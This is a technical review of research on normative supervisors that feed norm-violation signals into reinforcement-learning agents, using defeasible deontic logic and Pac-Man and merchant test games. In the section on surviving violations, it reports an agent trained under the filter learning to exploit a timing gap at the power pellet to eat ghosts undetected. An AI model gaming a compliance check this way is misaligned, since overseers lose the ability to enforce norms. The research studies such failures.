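# Using a supervisor's norm-violation signals as a second reinforcement-learning objective

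## Reinforcement learning, norms and the normative supervisor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers apply it to robots, traffic lights, self-driving cars and games. The reward usually describes the task but leaves out the laws, customs and moral rules that a person doing the same job would have to follow. A self-driving car that ignored traffic law, for example, would be close to useless even if it reached its destination quickly.

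One way to bring those rules in is a normative supervisor, a module outside the agent that uses written norms and the current state to determine which actions break a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built the first one in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, to keep an already trained agent from taking forbidden actions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, then used the same module during training, turning its norm-violation signals into a second reward that the agent learned from alongside its task reward.

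Most of the experiments come from this one group and use two small computer games. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) set up the games to produce difficult cases, such as exceptions, conflicts between norms and situations where every option violates a norm. Neufeld acknowledges that the games are simpler than real applications and may hide practical complications. The experiments are decent evidence of whether a method can handle a given kind of norm, but they provide almost no evidence of how it would perform in traffic.

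### How the agent learns

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, chooses an available action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. The next state may depend on chance, so the process specifies the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every state, and learning means finding a good policy.

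Good here means a high total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 200 points ten steps away adds only about 70 to the agent's present estimate. Penalties shrink in the same way, which matters when they represent broken norms.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one in each state. At the start it knows nothing of the kind. In Q-learning, the method behind most of the experiments, it starts with arbitrary values and corrects one of them after every move:

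Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracketed term is a new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the old value moves toward the new estimate. Suppose the stored value is 10, the reward is 9, the best next action has a value of 20, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 9 + 18 = 27, and the stored value rises from 10 to 11.7. During training the agent also takes some actions at random, because otherwise it would never learn the value of the actions it neglects. The method doesn't require a model of the environment.

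To learn a task and a set of norms together, the agent needs a process with two reward functions. The first rewards performance on the task. The second is zero when an action complies with the norms and negative when it does not. Each reward function has its own table of Q-values, updated separately, so the agent learns two values for every action: a task value, which estimates future task reward, and a norm value, which estimates future norm penalties.

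When each action has two values, there may no longer be a single best policy. One policy dominates another if it does better on both objectives. Neither policy dominates if one collects many points by breaking norms and the other scores modestly without breaking any, so someone has to decide how to combine the two values.

### Kinds of norm

This work uses two kinds of norms. Regulative norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and are usually conditional. O(p | q) makes p obligatory when q holds, and F(p | q) forbids p when q holds. A prohibition is an obligation of the opposite, so F(p | q) and O(not p | q) are the same norm.

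An action is weakly permitted when no norm forbids it. A strong permission is an explicit norm that makes an exception to a prohibition. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a University of Luxembourg dissertation that builds on the Vienna work, points out that logicians interpret a prohibition with such an exception in two ways. On one reading, whoever uses the exception still falls short of the ideal and commits a violation. On the other, there is no violation because the prohibition does not apply in that case. Alcaraz takes the second reading, and the Vienna supervisor also treats a strong permission as lifting the prohibition. The choice of reading determines whether a learning agent is penalized for using the exception.

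The other family consists of constitutive norms, or counts-as norms, under which one thing counts as another in a given context. They connect concrete events to the abstract terms that rules tend to use. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided the person is not the shop's manager. In Neufeld's hospital example, opening a certain file counts as violating a patient's privacy. Without this norm, someone who checks the event "file opened" against the ban on privacy violations will find nothing wrong.

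Unlike physical constraints, norms can be broken by an agent, and this has two consequences that appear in all the later experiments. The first is normative deadlock, a state in which every available action breaks some norm. In that state, a supervisor that only sorts actions into allowed and forbidden cannot guide the agent's choice. The second is the contrary-to-duty obligation, a norm for what to do once another norm has been broken. The standard example in the philosophical literature is that you must not murder, but if you do murder, you must do it gently.

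Neufeld separates two readings of such pairs. On the compensatory reading, obeying the second norm makes up for breaking the first, as paying damages might in some areas of law, so the agent may break the first as often as it likes if it then obeys the second. On the sub-ideal reading, the first norm still fully applies, and the second only limits the harm when a breach cannot be avoided. Nobody would read the murder example as compensatory. The experiments with the supervisor use the sub-ideal reading, which is also harder to teach.

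### Defeasible deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its textbook version cannot represent strong permissions, conflicting obligations or contrary-to-duty norms without contradictions. Many richer systems exist, but few have usable software. The Vienna group chose defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can defeat an earlier conclusion, partly because a program can compute all its conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

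The logic uses facts and three kinds of rules. A strict rule (→) holds without exception. A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it. A defeater (⇝) can only block the conclusion of another rule. A priority relation determines which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. The subscripts C and O, written here as plain letters, show whether a rule yields a fact or an obligation.

Neufeld's 2022 paper offers a driving case. A car must not proceed at a red light. It may turn right at a red light if that is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding. In a form that the early supervisor could use, the rules look like this:

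- r1: red ⇒O ¬proceed
- r2: O(¬proceed) ⇒O ¬turn_right
- r3: red, safe ⇝O turn_right

Rule r2 encodes the counts-as norm: since turning right is a way of proceeding, a ban on proceeding also applies to turning right. Rule r3 is the permission. If the only fact is that the light is red, r1 forbids proceeding, r2 then forbids turning right, and the car has to wait. If the turn is also known to be safe, r3 blocks the conclusion of r2, which lifts the ban on turning right. The general ban on proceeding still applies to driving straight on. The permission does not oblige the car to turn. Here an additional fact removes a conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic.

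Now let the same car carry a dying child to hospital. Two more rules, again adapted from Neufeld, bear on its speed:

- r4: ⇒O ¬speed
- r5: dying_child ⇒O speed
- priority: r5 > r4

Rule r4 has no condition, so it always applies. Because of the priority, the duty to speed follows and overrides the speed limit. Without the priority, r4 and r5 would block each other, and neither the duty to speed nor the duty not to speed would follow.

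A proof of an obligation in this logic has three steps. The first is to find a rule for the obligation whose conditions are all proved. The second is to collect every rule for the opposite. The third is to show that each of these opposing rules fails, either because one of its conditions is refuted or because a stronger applicable rule for the obligation beats it. The opposite must also not follow from facts and strict rules alone, since nothing can defeat those. In the hospital case, r5 supports the obligation to speed, r4 is the only opposing rule, and r4 fails because r5 has priority over it. The result is written +∂O speed, which means "it is defeasibly provable that speeding is obligatory". The sign −∂ marks statements that an exhaustive search has failed to prove.

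Such a proof shows only that the obligation follows from the supplied facts and rules, so a badly written rule will produce wrong obligations even if the proof is valid. But anyone who doubts the verdict can use the proof to see which rules applied and which were overridden. Research in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) uses the same logic to encode real traffic rules, those for overtaking in Queensland, Australia, including the ban on overtaking on the left.

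Neufeld also raises a doubt about the speeding case. Once r5 overrides r4, the supervisor classifies speeding as fully compliant, and a learning agent gets no penalty for it. That seems right when the emergency is nobody's fault. But if the agent's own earlier choices caused the conflict, one might want it to receive some penalty so that it learns to avoid such situations. The logic alone does not distinguish the two cases.

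### The supervisor's loop

The supervisor consists of two translators and a reasoner. It runs in the agent's control loop, between the component that identifies the current state and the policy that picks an action, and repeats the same steps each time the agent reaches a new state.

The first translator turns the state into facts. In the simplest arrangement, every state has a set of labels, such as "red" or "safe". Each of the state's labels becomes a fact, and every other label becomes a negated fact. The supervisor therefore needs no map of the environment and no knowledge of what the agent has learned, but it cannot reason about a hazard that no label describes.

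The second translator turns obligations and prohibitions into defeasible rules, even when they have no exceptions yet, so that somebody can add an exception later without rewriting the rest. It turns permissions into defeaters. It also adds rules that the agent can do only one thing at a time, so that a duty to brake forbids every other action. To save time, it writes a counts-as rule only when its context has come up.

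Together, the facts and rules form a logical theory. The supervisor passes it to SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover for defeasible logic, which returns a list of conclusions and shows whether each is provable or refuted, and whether by strict rules or only defeasibly. SPINdle can process thousands of rules in under three seconds, which is quick for a legal query but slow for an agent that makes millions of moves, and this delay becomes a problem again when training gets longer.

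In the last step the supervisor judges each available action. The original version checks whether a prohibition of that action is among the conclusions. For the car at the red light with a safe gap in the traffic, it would find that driving straight on is prohibited but turning right and waiting are not. A later version checks which obligations would be left unmet if the agent took the action, which allows a wider range of norms. In a deadlock the supervisor ranks the actions by how much they violate the norms.

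All of this requires the norms to be written in a structured form. Alcaraz counts this among the main weaknesses of the approach, because writing the norms and their exceptions takes much expert knowledge and limits how far the method can scale.

### The two test games

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze eating food pellets while ghosts wander around. It can go north, south, east or west, or stand still. The agent gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point every time step and 500 if a ghost catches it. If the agent eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each.

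Neufeld uses two sizes of the game. The full game has a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that move at random. The highest possible score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. The miniature has a 5-by-3 grid with 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one blue ghost, and its highest possible score is 799 points, or 599 without eating the ghost. Neufeld uses the miniature for plain Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state-action pair and would need far too large a table for the full maze.

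The norms conflict with the goal of scoring points. "Vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. "Vegetarian" Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost but may eat the orange one. "Benevolent" Pac-Man should behave exactly like the vegan, but its only obligation is to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Further counts-as norms define eating a ghost in terms of positions on the grid. This chain of norms tests whether the supervisor can get from an abstract duty to a concrete step.

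If Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is directly to the north in row 4, the supervisor generates a rule that places the ghost in Pac-Man's northern range. Moving north then counts as eating the ghost, so SPINdle derives that moving north is forbidden. Because the ghost's next move is unknown, the rules cautiously treat any move that could reasonably end in eating it as a violation. In the full maze, this leads to deadlocks when scared ghosts close in from both ends of a corridor, because every action, including standing still, may end in eating a ghost.

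The second game is the Travelling Merchant. The agent crosses a forest, divided into cells, to reach a market on the far side. It cannot turn back. On the way it can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks, then pick them up. It earns rewards for extracting these goods, picking them up and delivering them. Bandits attack in some areas, which are marked as dangerous. The agent can end an attack by fighting, which saves its goods, or by unloading them. It can also try to escape, but this usually fails (always, in the dissertation's version).

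The "pacifist" merchant is subject to three norms:

- ⇒O ¬at_danger (it must stay out of dangerous areas)
- at_danger, attacked ⇒O negotiate (if attacked in one, it must negotiate)
- attacked, unload →C negotiate (under attack, unloading its goods counts as negotiating)

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, writes the first norm informally as O(at_danger), which would oblige the merchant to seek out danger. The missing negation is a slip, since the formal rule beside it includes one and the dissertation states the norm as a prohibition.

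The map contains two dangerous areas where the merchant must not be. It has to cross the first to reach the market, so it faces a deadlock there and breaks a norm whatever it does. Unloading breaks one norm and fighting breaks two, but fighting is more profitable because the merchant keeps its goods. The second area is avoidable, but the route through it is more profitable. A merchant that has learned its norms on the sub-ideal reading gives up its goods in the first area and walks around the second. The agent's route on the map shows which of these behaviours it has learned.

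Another set of norms, for an "environmentally friendly" merchant, tests exceptions. Taking wood counts as deforestation and is forbidden, but a merchant with no wood may pick some up. A merchant that follows these norms and still pursues its own interest arrives at the market with exactly one piece of wood.

### Three ways to use the verdicts

A designer can connect a supervisor to the agent in at least three ways. One is filtering, which the papers call online compliance checking (OCC). The agent learns its task without regard to norms, so its task values do not reflect them. In operation, it may choose only among the actions that the supervisor rates as least in violation, and the theorem prover must run throughout.

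The designer can also turn the verdicts into penalties and subtract them from the task reward during training. The agent then learns a single value that combines points and violations, so its behavior depends critically on the size of the penalty. If eating a scared ghost earns 200 points and the penalty for the violation is 100, eating it still yields a net reward of 100, and the agent will learn to do it. AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, takes roughly this approach, with artificial judges scoring the agent's conduct and the score going into the reward. Alcaraz now considers this acceptable for ethical questions, where compromise is normal, but a mistake for norms, because it turns an obligation into a preference that a high enough reward can outweigh.

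Norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL) turns the supervisor's verdicts into a second reward, and the agent learns a norm value separately from its task value. The designer can then give compliance priority over the task reward, however large. Since the norm value covers future penalties as well as immediate ones, the agent can learn to avoid a path that leads to a deadlock several moves later. After training, the agent can run without the theorem prover, but it then retains the norms only as learned numbers, from which nobody can tell which rule an action broke or why.

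## Filtering alone: what blocking forbidden actions achieves

Filtering leaves the trained agent and its task values as they are. The supervisor only removes forbidden actions from the list of available ones before the agent chooses.

### The procedure

In each new state, the supervisor and the agent go through these steps:

1. The supervisor combines the facts of the state with the norms and runs SPINdle once.
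2. It deletes every action a for which SPINdle proves +∂O ¬a, meaning that a is forbidden.
3. If any actions remain, the agent takes the one with the highest task value.
4. If none remain, the supervisor scores all the actions by how badly they conflict with the norms, and the agent chooses among those with the best score.

An obligation needs no separate step, since a duty to take one action forbids all the others and step 2 deletes them.

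In step 4, the "lesser evil" step, the supervisor runs SPINdle again for each action, adding as a fact that the action is obligatory. Facts override defeasible rules, so the prover's log lists every applicable rule against the action as defeated and every applicable rule in its favour as applied. In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues scored each action as the number of applied rules minus the number of defeated ones, and kept the highest-scoring actions. In the 2024 article Neufeld describes the step more simply, as counting the applicable rules that conflict with each action and keeping the actions with the lowest count. The preference for breaking as few norms as possible comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas.

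In one logged Pac-Man state, a scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man and another is just around the corner to the northwest. Under the vegan norm, moving east, moving west and standing still all score the same, so the agent chooses among them by its task values. Neufeld then adds a contrary-to-duty norm: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must stand still while doing so. Moving in either direction now conflicts with one more rule, so standing still is the only action left.

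Counting violations treats all rules as equally serious, so a designer who thinks eating the blue ghost is worse than eating the orange one has to forbid it twice. That works, but it also makes the scores depend on how someone happened to divide the norms into rules. For this version of the supervisor, Neufeld could not prove in general that the lesser-evil step picks the action with the fewest violations.

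### Pac-Man in the full maze

The full-size experiments used two kinds of agent, which both learned from a few features of the game instead of a table. The "safe" agent does not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones and learns to avoid both. The "hungry" agent can tell them apart and learns to hunt the scared ones, so it is the harder test for a filter.

In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games per test. Without the supervisor, the hungry agent ate 1.70 ghosts per game, won 87% of its games and scored 1,503.5 points on average. With the supervisor and the vegan norm, it ate no ghosts, won 92% of its games and averaged 1,211.67 points. The score fell because the agent no longer earned points for eating ghosts.

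In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) trained the agents for 250 games instead of 100 and tested each one over 1,000 games. The table shows results from this larger series, except for the row with the doubled ban on eating the blue ghost, which comes from a further test in Neufeld's dissertation.

| Norms | Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
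|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegan, blue ghost forbidden twice | Hungry | 90.6% | 1,208 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Vegetarian | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, power pellets off limits | Hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
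| Vegan, regions around power pellets off limits | Hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The filter cut the hungry agent's consumption from 1.74 ghosts per game to 0.043 and left its share of wins almost unchanged. The filter had a perfect record in the 100-game test of 2021, but the agent ate 43 ghosts in the longer test of 1,000 games, so 100 games were too few to establish full compliance.

The result is about as good as that of an earlier system by Noothigattu and colleagues, who introduced the vegan game in 2019 and trained their agent to follow the norm. Their agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games and scored slightly higher, with 1,268.5 points.

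A second prohibition on eating the blue ghost also had the intended effect. When Pac-Man had to eat one of the two ghosts, it nearly always ate the orange one. In the two exceptions, the blue ghost alone had trapped Pac-Man in a dead end.

Neufeld ran another test to show that the filter can resolve a direct conflict between norms. She added a duty to eat the orange ghost whenever it was in range and gave that duty priority over the vegan norm. The dissertation lists 0.034 orange ghosts eaten per game, far fewer than the 0.79 that Pac-Man ate when it merely had permission. The 0.034 is probably a copying error. It is identical to the figure for the test with the doubled prohibition, and the average score of 1,343.50 is far too high for an agent that ate almost no ghosts and won 89.3% of its games. It is therefore unclear from the printed figures whether the filter resolved the conflict.

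### The violations that survived

The supervisor writes a report whenever it finds no compliant action. Neufeld reviewed the reports from the vegan games and found that every eaten ghost came from a normative deadlock. In nearly all of these deadlocks, Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. In the one exception in 2,000 games, he was in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

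Neufeld also proves that no other kind of deadlock can occur in this maze under the vegan norm. Where three or more directions are open, two ghosts cannot threaten all of them, so at least one move is compliant. Where two are open, a deadlock requires both ghosts, and in a dead end it requires only one.

The proof covers states in which the supervisor finds every action forbidden. It does not cover actions that the supervisor allows but that then break the norm. Neufeld and colleagues found such a case in the vegetarian tests of 2021, when Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games and the supervisor filed no report. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered the cell with the power pellet in the same step. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not yet scared, so moving there did not count as eating it. But the game makes the ghost scared immediately after Pac-Man moves, before determining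 which of them eats the other.

The paper compares this to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognize the act as unethical. The remedy was another norm, which forbade Pac-Man to enter four points in the maze marked as dangerous when a ghost was near. In the next 100 games it ate no blue ghosts, though its wins fell from 94% to 87%. The drop was probably noise, because over 1,000 games the agent with the danger norm won 90.1% and the agent without it won 89.3%. The extra norm guards against a rare event, and neither agent ate a blue ghost in the longer test, so the evidence that it helps is also thin.

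An ordinary agent causes this event rarely and by accident, but an agent that learns with the filter active can learn to exploit it. In another of Neufeld's experiments, the filter was already active while an agent learned to play miniature Pac-Man. The agent learned to bring about the coincidence at the power pellet because it could earn points there without being blocked. It ate 0.138 ghosts per game and triggered no violation reports.

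### Changing the norms and reading the record

A filter works as soon as it is attached, and changing the norms requires no new training. To turn the vegan agent into a vegetarian, Neufeld could either delete the rule that eating an orange ghost counts as eating a ghost or add a permission to eat orange ghosts. Both edits produced the same behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues point out that if the norms were trained into the agent, the designer would have to retrain it from scratch after each such change.

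The supervisor can also log all of SPINdle's conclusions during a game. A violation report contains the time, the state, the available actions and the supervisor's answer. Anyone investigating a violation can resubmit the state and see which rules applied. The deadlock analysis above relied on these reports, and a ghost missing from them helped reveal the power-pellet case.

The drawback of filtering is that the theorem prover, SPINdle, runs at every step. In the vegan tests, the rule set rarely exceeded 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most. The lesser-evil step took 45.6 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough for Pac-Man on a laptop, but Neufeld expects problems in applications with larger rule sets or less time to decide.

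### The merchant game and temporal logic

The merchant game needed the later version of the supervisor because the original cannot handle every duty. Suppose the merchant must negotiate, and unloading its goods counts as negotiating. The original version works by proving actions forbidden, so it would need a rule that turns the duty to negotiate into a duty to unload. If a second action also counted as negotiating, a similar rule would make that action obligatory too. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each duty would then forbid the other action.

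In the later version, the supervisor avoids this by considering each action separately and assuming that the merchant takes it. If the merchant unloads, the supervisor can infer that it negotiates, which meets the duty. If the merchant fights, the supervisor can't infer this and records a violation. Neufeld proves that the lesser-evil step in this version always returns the actions with the fewest violations, but the supervisor has to run SPINdle once per available action at every step.

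With this supervisor attached, both merchants behaved as their norms required. The environmentally friendly one picked up a single piece of wood and left the other trees alone. The pacifist gave up its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and then walked around the second. These are single runs on one map with no randomness, so they show that the method can represent such norms but give little evidence of how reliable it is. The detour also required no planning, because a safe move was still available when the merchant reached the edge of the second area, and the filter only had to block the unsafe one.

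Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used the same game to examine an established alternative, which is to specify safety requirements in linear temporal logic and build a "shield" that keeps a learning agent from breaking them. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "next".

The authors first prove that no formula of this logic can represent an obligation itself. Denying an obligation grants a permission, which nobody can violate. An agent that fulfils the obligation would therefore make both the formula and its denial true, which is a contradiction. The logic can, however, describe behaviour that breaks no norm. For example, a duty to do p whenever q holds becomes "always, if q, then p". The authors wrote an algorithm that derives such formulas from a set of norms, including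 exceptions and counts-as rules. For the environmentally friendly merchant, it gave the same path as the supervisor.

The pacifist merchant was the difficult case, because neither formula tried for it expresses "stay out of danger if you can, and negotiate if you can't". The formula for full compliance amounts to "never be in danger", so the merchant cannot leave the area around its home. The formula for weak compliance tolerates a breach as long as the agent obeys the contrary-to-duty norm. The ban on dangerous areas then has no effect, and the most profitable path leads through both of them, with the merchant unloading its goods each time.

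A second weakness is that the formulas mention only states, not actions, so the algorithm has to describe cutting down a tree as "at a tree now, at wood next". Walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying fits the same description, so the formula would forbid that too. This did no harm on the paper's map, but it could on another.

The temporal-logic paths were chosen by hand because the shielding software was not ready. The pacifist result doesn't depend on that, since the fault lies in what the formulas allow. The result doesn't show that a filter is generally better than a shield. A shield can use a model of the environment to block a move that would probably lead to a violation later, whereas the supervisor checks only the current state.

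### Late detours and avoidable deadlocks

Neufeld illustrates the first drawback of this short-sightedness with a self-driving car. The car has planned its route without considering local rules, and the route includes a private road it may not enter. The filter does nothing until the car reaches the road, and then makes it turn round and find another way. A car that had taken the rule into account from the start would have arrived sooner.

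The fault is in the task values, which the agent learns as if it could always take the best next action, even one that the filter will later remove. The value of driving towards the private road therefore includes the time saved by using it, and nothing corrects this estimate after training.

The Pac-Man test with the power pellets off limits shows how much filtering can hurt performance. The agent won only 13.9% of its games, although it does not need the pellets to win. Neufeld gives two reasons. The ban created eight more places where ghosts could trap the agent. Also, the forbidden move still had the highest task value, and the second-best action was sometimes to stand still, which Pac-Man did until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. Adding a filter also reduces wins in miniature Pac-Man, where there is little room for a detour.

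The second drawback, which is more serious for anyone who cares mainly about compliance, is that a filter can allow a legal action that later leads to an unavoidable violation. Suppose that the road leading to the private road is one-way. When the car arrives, it can only enter the private road or reverse, and both are violations. The filter didn't block any earlier move because each one was legal. Alcaraz, from outside the Vienna group, makes the same criticism.

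Something like this probably happened in the full maze. Under the same vegan norm and filter, the hungry agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games and the safe agent ate 20. The hungry agent's task values still led it towards scared ghosts, and the filter blocked only the final move. By then, a second ghost might have closed the other exit.

A designer can add a norm to keep an agent out of a known trap, as the danger norm did at the power pellets. Neufeld doesn't consider this a general solution, because it may not always be possible to write coherent rules for avoiding such situations.

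## Turning the supervisor's verdicts into a learning signal

Filtering prevents an agent from trying forbidden actions, so the agent learns nothing about them. To learn to avoid violations, it has to commit some during training and be penalized for them. The designer then has to decide which actions to penalize, and by how much.

### The violation flag

In 2022 Neufeld left the first decision to the supervisor. When the agent picks an action a in state s, SPINdle runs on the facts of the state and the norms, and the second reward is:

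- p, a fixed negative number, if SPINdle proves +∂O ¬a, which means that a is forbidden
- 0 otherwise

Producing a violation flag takes less work than filtering. The supervisor checks whether one action is a violation instead of sorting the whole list of actions, and it never has to find a lesser evil.

The penalty depends on the state and the action, not on what happens next. Pac-Man receives a penalty for stepping towards a scared ghost even if the ghost then moves away, but receives none for accidentally eating a ghost at the power pellet.

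The size of p does not matter for the norm objective. Any policy's total discounted penalty with p = −50 is fifty times its total with p = −1. Multiplying every policy's total by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the same policies are maximally compliant. Neufeld proves this in general and then uses −1. The proof covers only the norm objective, but if the designer adds the norm value to the task value, the size of p matters because it changes the norm value's size relative to the task value.

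*NormGym* (2026), a test environment in which agents move around a grid under a hidden norm, shows the calculation that a single combined reward requires. An agent earns 10 points for each of two goals and loses 0.1 for every step, 5 for a collision it chose to cause and 20 for breaking the norm. The designers picked 20 because it cancels the reward for both goals and exceeds the 10 points an agent could save on steps in a 100-step episode. With 300 steps, a forbidden shortcut could in principle save up to 30 points, and the designers would have to raise the penalty. A separate norm value avoids this calculation, at least until the two values are combined.

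### Why "provably forbidden" is too narrow

The 2022 flag depends on SPINdle finding a proof that the concrete action is forbidden. That sounds harmless, but such a proof often doesn't exist even when the violation is obvious. Suppose that breaking the law is forbidden and that jaywalking counts as breaking the law:

- ⇒O ¬break_law
- jaywalk →C break_law

From these two rules, SPINdle can prove that breaking the law is forbidden but not that jaywalking is, because a counts-as rule transfers facts, not prohibitions. The flag would therefore stay at zero for a jaywalker. The early supervisor avoided this problem by using the same kind of rule as the red-light example, O(¬break_law) ⇒O ¬jaywalk, which derives one prohibition from another.

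For duties the trick fails. Neufeld shows this with a pacifist merchant whose norms have changed in two ways. The ban on dangerous areas is gone, and singing now counts as negotiating, just as unloading does under attack. When bandits attack, the merchant must negotiate, so it should be free to sing or to unload, and only something like fighting should cost it a penalty. In the style of the jaywalking rule, the two counts-as norms become:

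- c1: O(negotiate), attacked ⇒O unload
- c2: O(negotiate) ⇒O sing

Each duty forbids the action the other requires, and this clash made the original filter unsuitable for the merchant game. In the dissertation, Neufeld concludes that both actions are then forbidden. The rules that allow only one action at a time also forbid fighting, so the merchant would receive the same penalty for either correct action as for fighting. Dropping these rules would remove the clash, but nothing else in the norms forbids fighting.

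### Obligatory but not provably done

The 2024 article replaces the test with the one behind the later version of filtering. The supervisor adds the chosen action to the facts and looks for any statement x about which SPINdle reaches two conclusions:

- +∂O x: x is provably obligatory
- −∂C x: x is not provably the case

Each such x gives one violation, ¬x. For example, if you ought to buy milk and nothing shows that you did, the violation is not buying milk.

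With this test, the counts-as norms can go back to their plain form, "unload, attacked →C negotiate" and "sing →C negotiate". Singing and unloading then both meet the duty to negotiate, and fighting raises the flag without anyone having to forbid it or specify that it isn't negotiating.

This test is convenient, but it reports a violation whenever there is no proof that the agent met its duty, even if there is also no proof that the agent broke it. The environmentally friendly merchant, for example, has a standing duty to be environmentally friendly, and ordinary walking doesn't prove that it is or isn't. Without further rules, every step through the forest would be a violation. The dissertation therefore adds a default rule, ⇒C environment, under which the merchant is being friendly to the environment unless something shows otherwise. If a rule-writer forgets such a default, the agent is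 penalized for everything it does.

Permissions also become harder to write. One example is the permission to turn right at a red light when it is safe. Turning right strictly counts as proceeding, so once "turns right" is a fact, SPINdle proves that the car proceeds, and no permission can undo that. Neufeld instead adds the action as a defeasible assumption, which the permission blocks. The supervisor then correctly finds no violation, but for the odd reason that it can no longer conclude that the car turned right. The dissertation's rules for this case also lack a default that the car is not proceeding, so even waiting at the light would count as a violation.

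### Counting the violations

The new test can do more than raise a flag, since the number of statements that pass it gives a violation count for the action. The algorithm is short:

1. Take the theory made up of the state's facts, the norms and the chosen action.
2. Start SPINdle and set the count to 0.
3. Run SPINdle once and store all its conclusions.
4. Go through every literal in the theory, a literal being a basic statement or its negation.
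5. For each literal x, check whether the conclusions include both +∂O x and −∂C x. If they do, add 1 to the count.
6. Return the count.

A program has to do steps 4 to 6 outside the logic, because no rule in defeasible deontic logic can have "x is not provable" as its condition. Only step 3 calls the theorem prover, and the prover's running time grows in proportion to the size of the theory. The flag is −1 when the count is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so a designer who already computes the flag can get the count from the same run of the prover.

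### Fight or unload

The pacifist merchant, with its original three norms, shows why the count is useful. The merchant can't avoid the first dangerous area, and its choice of action there determines only whether it meets the duty to negotiate.

| Action under attack | Duty to stay out of danger | Duty to negotiate | Violation count | Violation flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Unmet | Unmet | 2 | −1 |
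| Try to escape | Unmet | Unmet | 2 | −1 |
| Unload | Unmet | Met | 1 | −1 |

Neufeld trained a merchant with the flag alone. It learned to walk around the second dangerous area but wrongly fought in the first. Fighting and unloading had the same norm value, so the merchant chose by task value, which was higher for fighting. The 2022 paper had predicted this kind of failure from an abstract example. The training run already used the newer definition of a violation, so the flag caused the failure, not the narrow test for forbidden actions.

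A filter needs extra rules for the half that the agent got right, which was staying out of the dangerous area. Being in a dangerous area is a property of a state, but a filter can only block actions, so the dissertation had to add rules defining which moves count as entering danger. A learning agent doesn't need these rules. Stepping into the area brings no immediate penalty, but the next state carries a penalty of −1 whatever the agent does there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a single step spent inside, the update rule gives the move a norm value of 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Walking around has a norm value of 0, so the agent learns to turn away before it enters the area.

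When Neufeld added the count as a tie-breaker between actions of equal norm value, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first area and still avoided the second. The dissertation reports the same contrast on a more spread-out map after 3,000 training episodes. A couple of runs are enough to show this because the outcome follows from the arithmetic in the table, but they don't show how well the count works in a game that involves chance.

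Neufeld keeps the flag as the reward and stores the violation counts in a separate table. Using the count itself as the penalty, −2 for fighting and −1 for unloading, would bring back the question of how large each penalty should be. The agent would have to weigh a large violation now against several small ones later, and in a complicated environment it is hard to predict what it would then do. Alcaraz describes the method as if it did use the count, with a second reward equal to the number of violations in the latest transition.

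The flag still allows that trade, though, because it gives the same penalty to a step that breaks five norms as to a step that breaks one. If an agent can either break five norms in one step or break one norm in each of two successive steps, the flag gives −1 for the first option and −1.9 for the second (again with a discount factor of 0.9), so the agent will break the five. The count can't correct this because it is used only when the norm values are equal. The 2024 article describes a maximally compliant policy as one that minimizes the expected count of violations. Strictly, such a policy minimizes the discounted number of steps with at least one violation.

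### What the count measures

The supervisor now counts distinct unmet obligations, whereas its first version counted rules. If a traffic law and a company handbook both forbid speeding, SPINdle derives a single obligation not to speed, and a speeding driver commits one violation. Similarly, adding a second rule against eating the blue ghost would not change the count.

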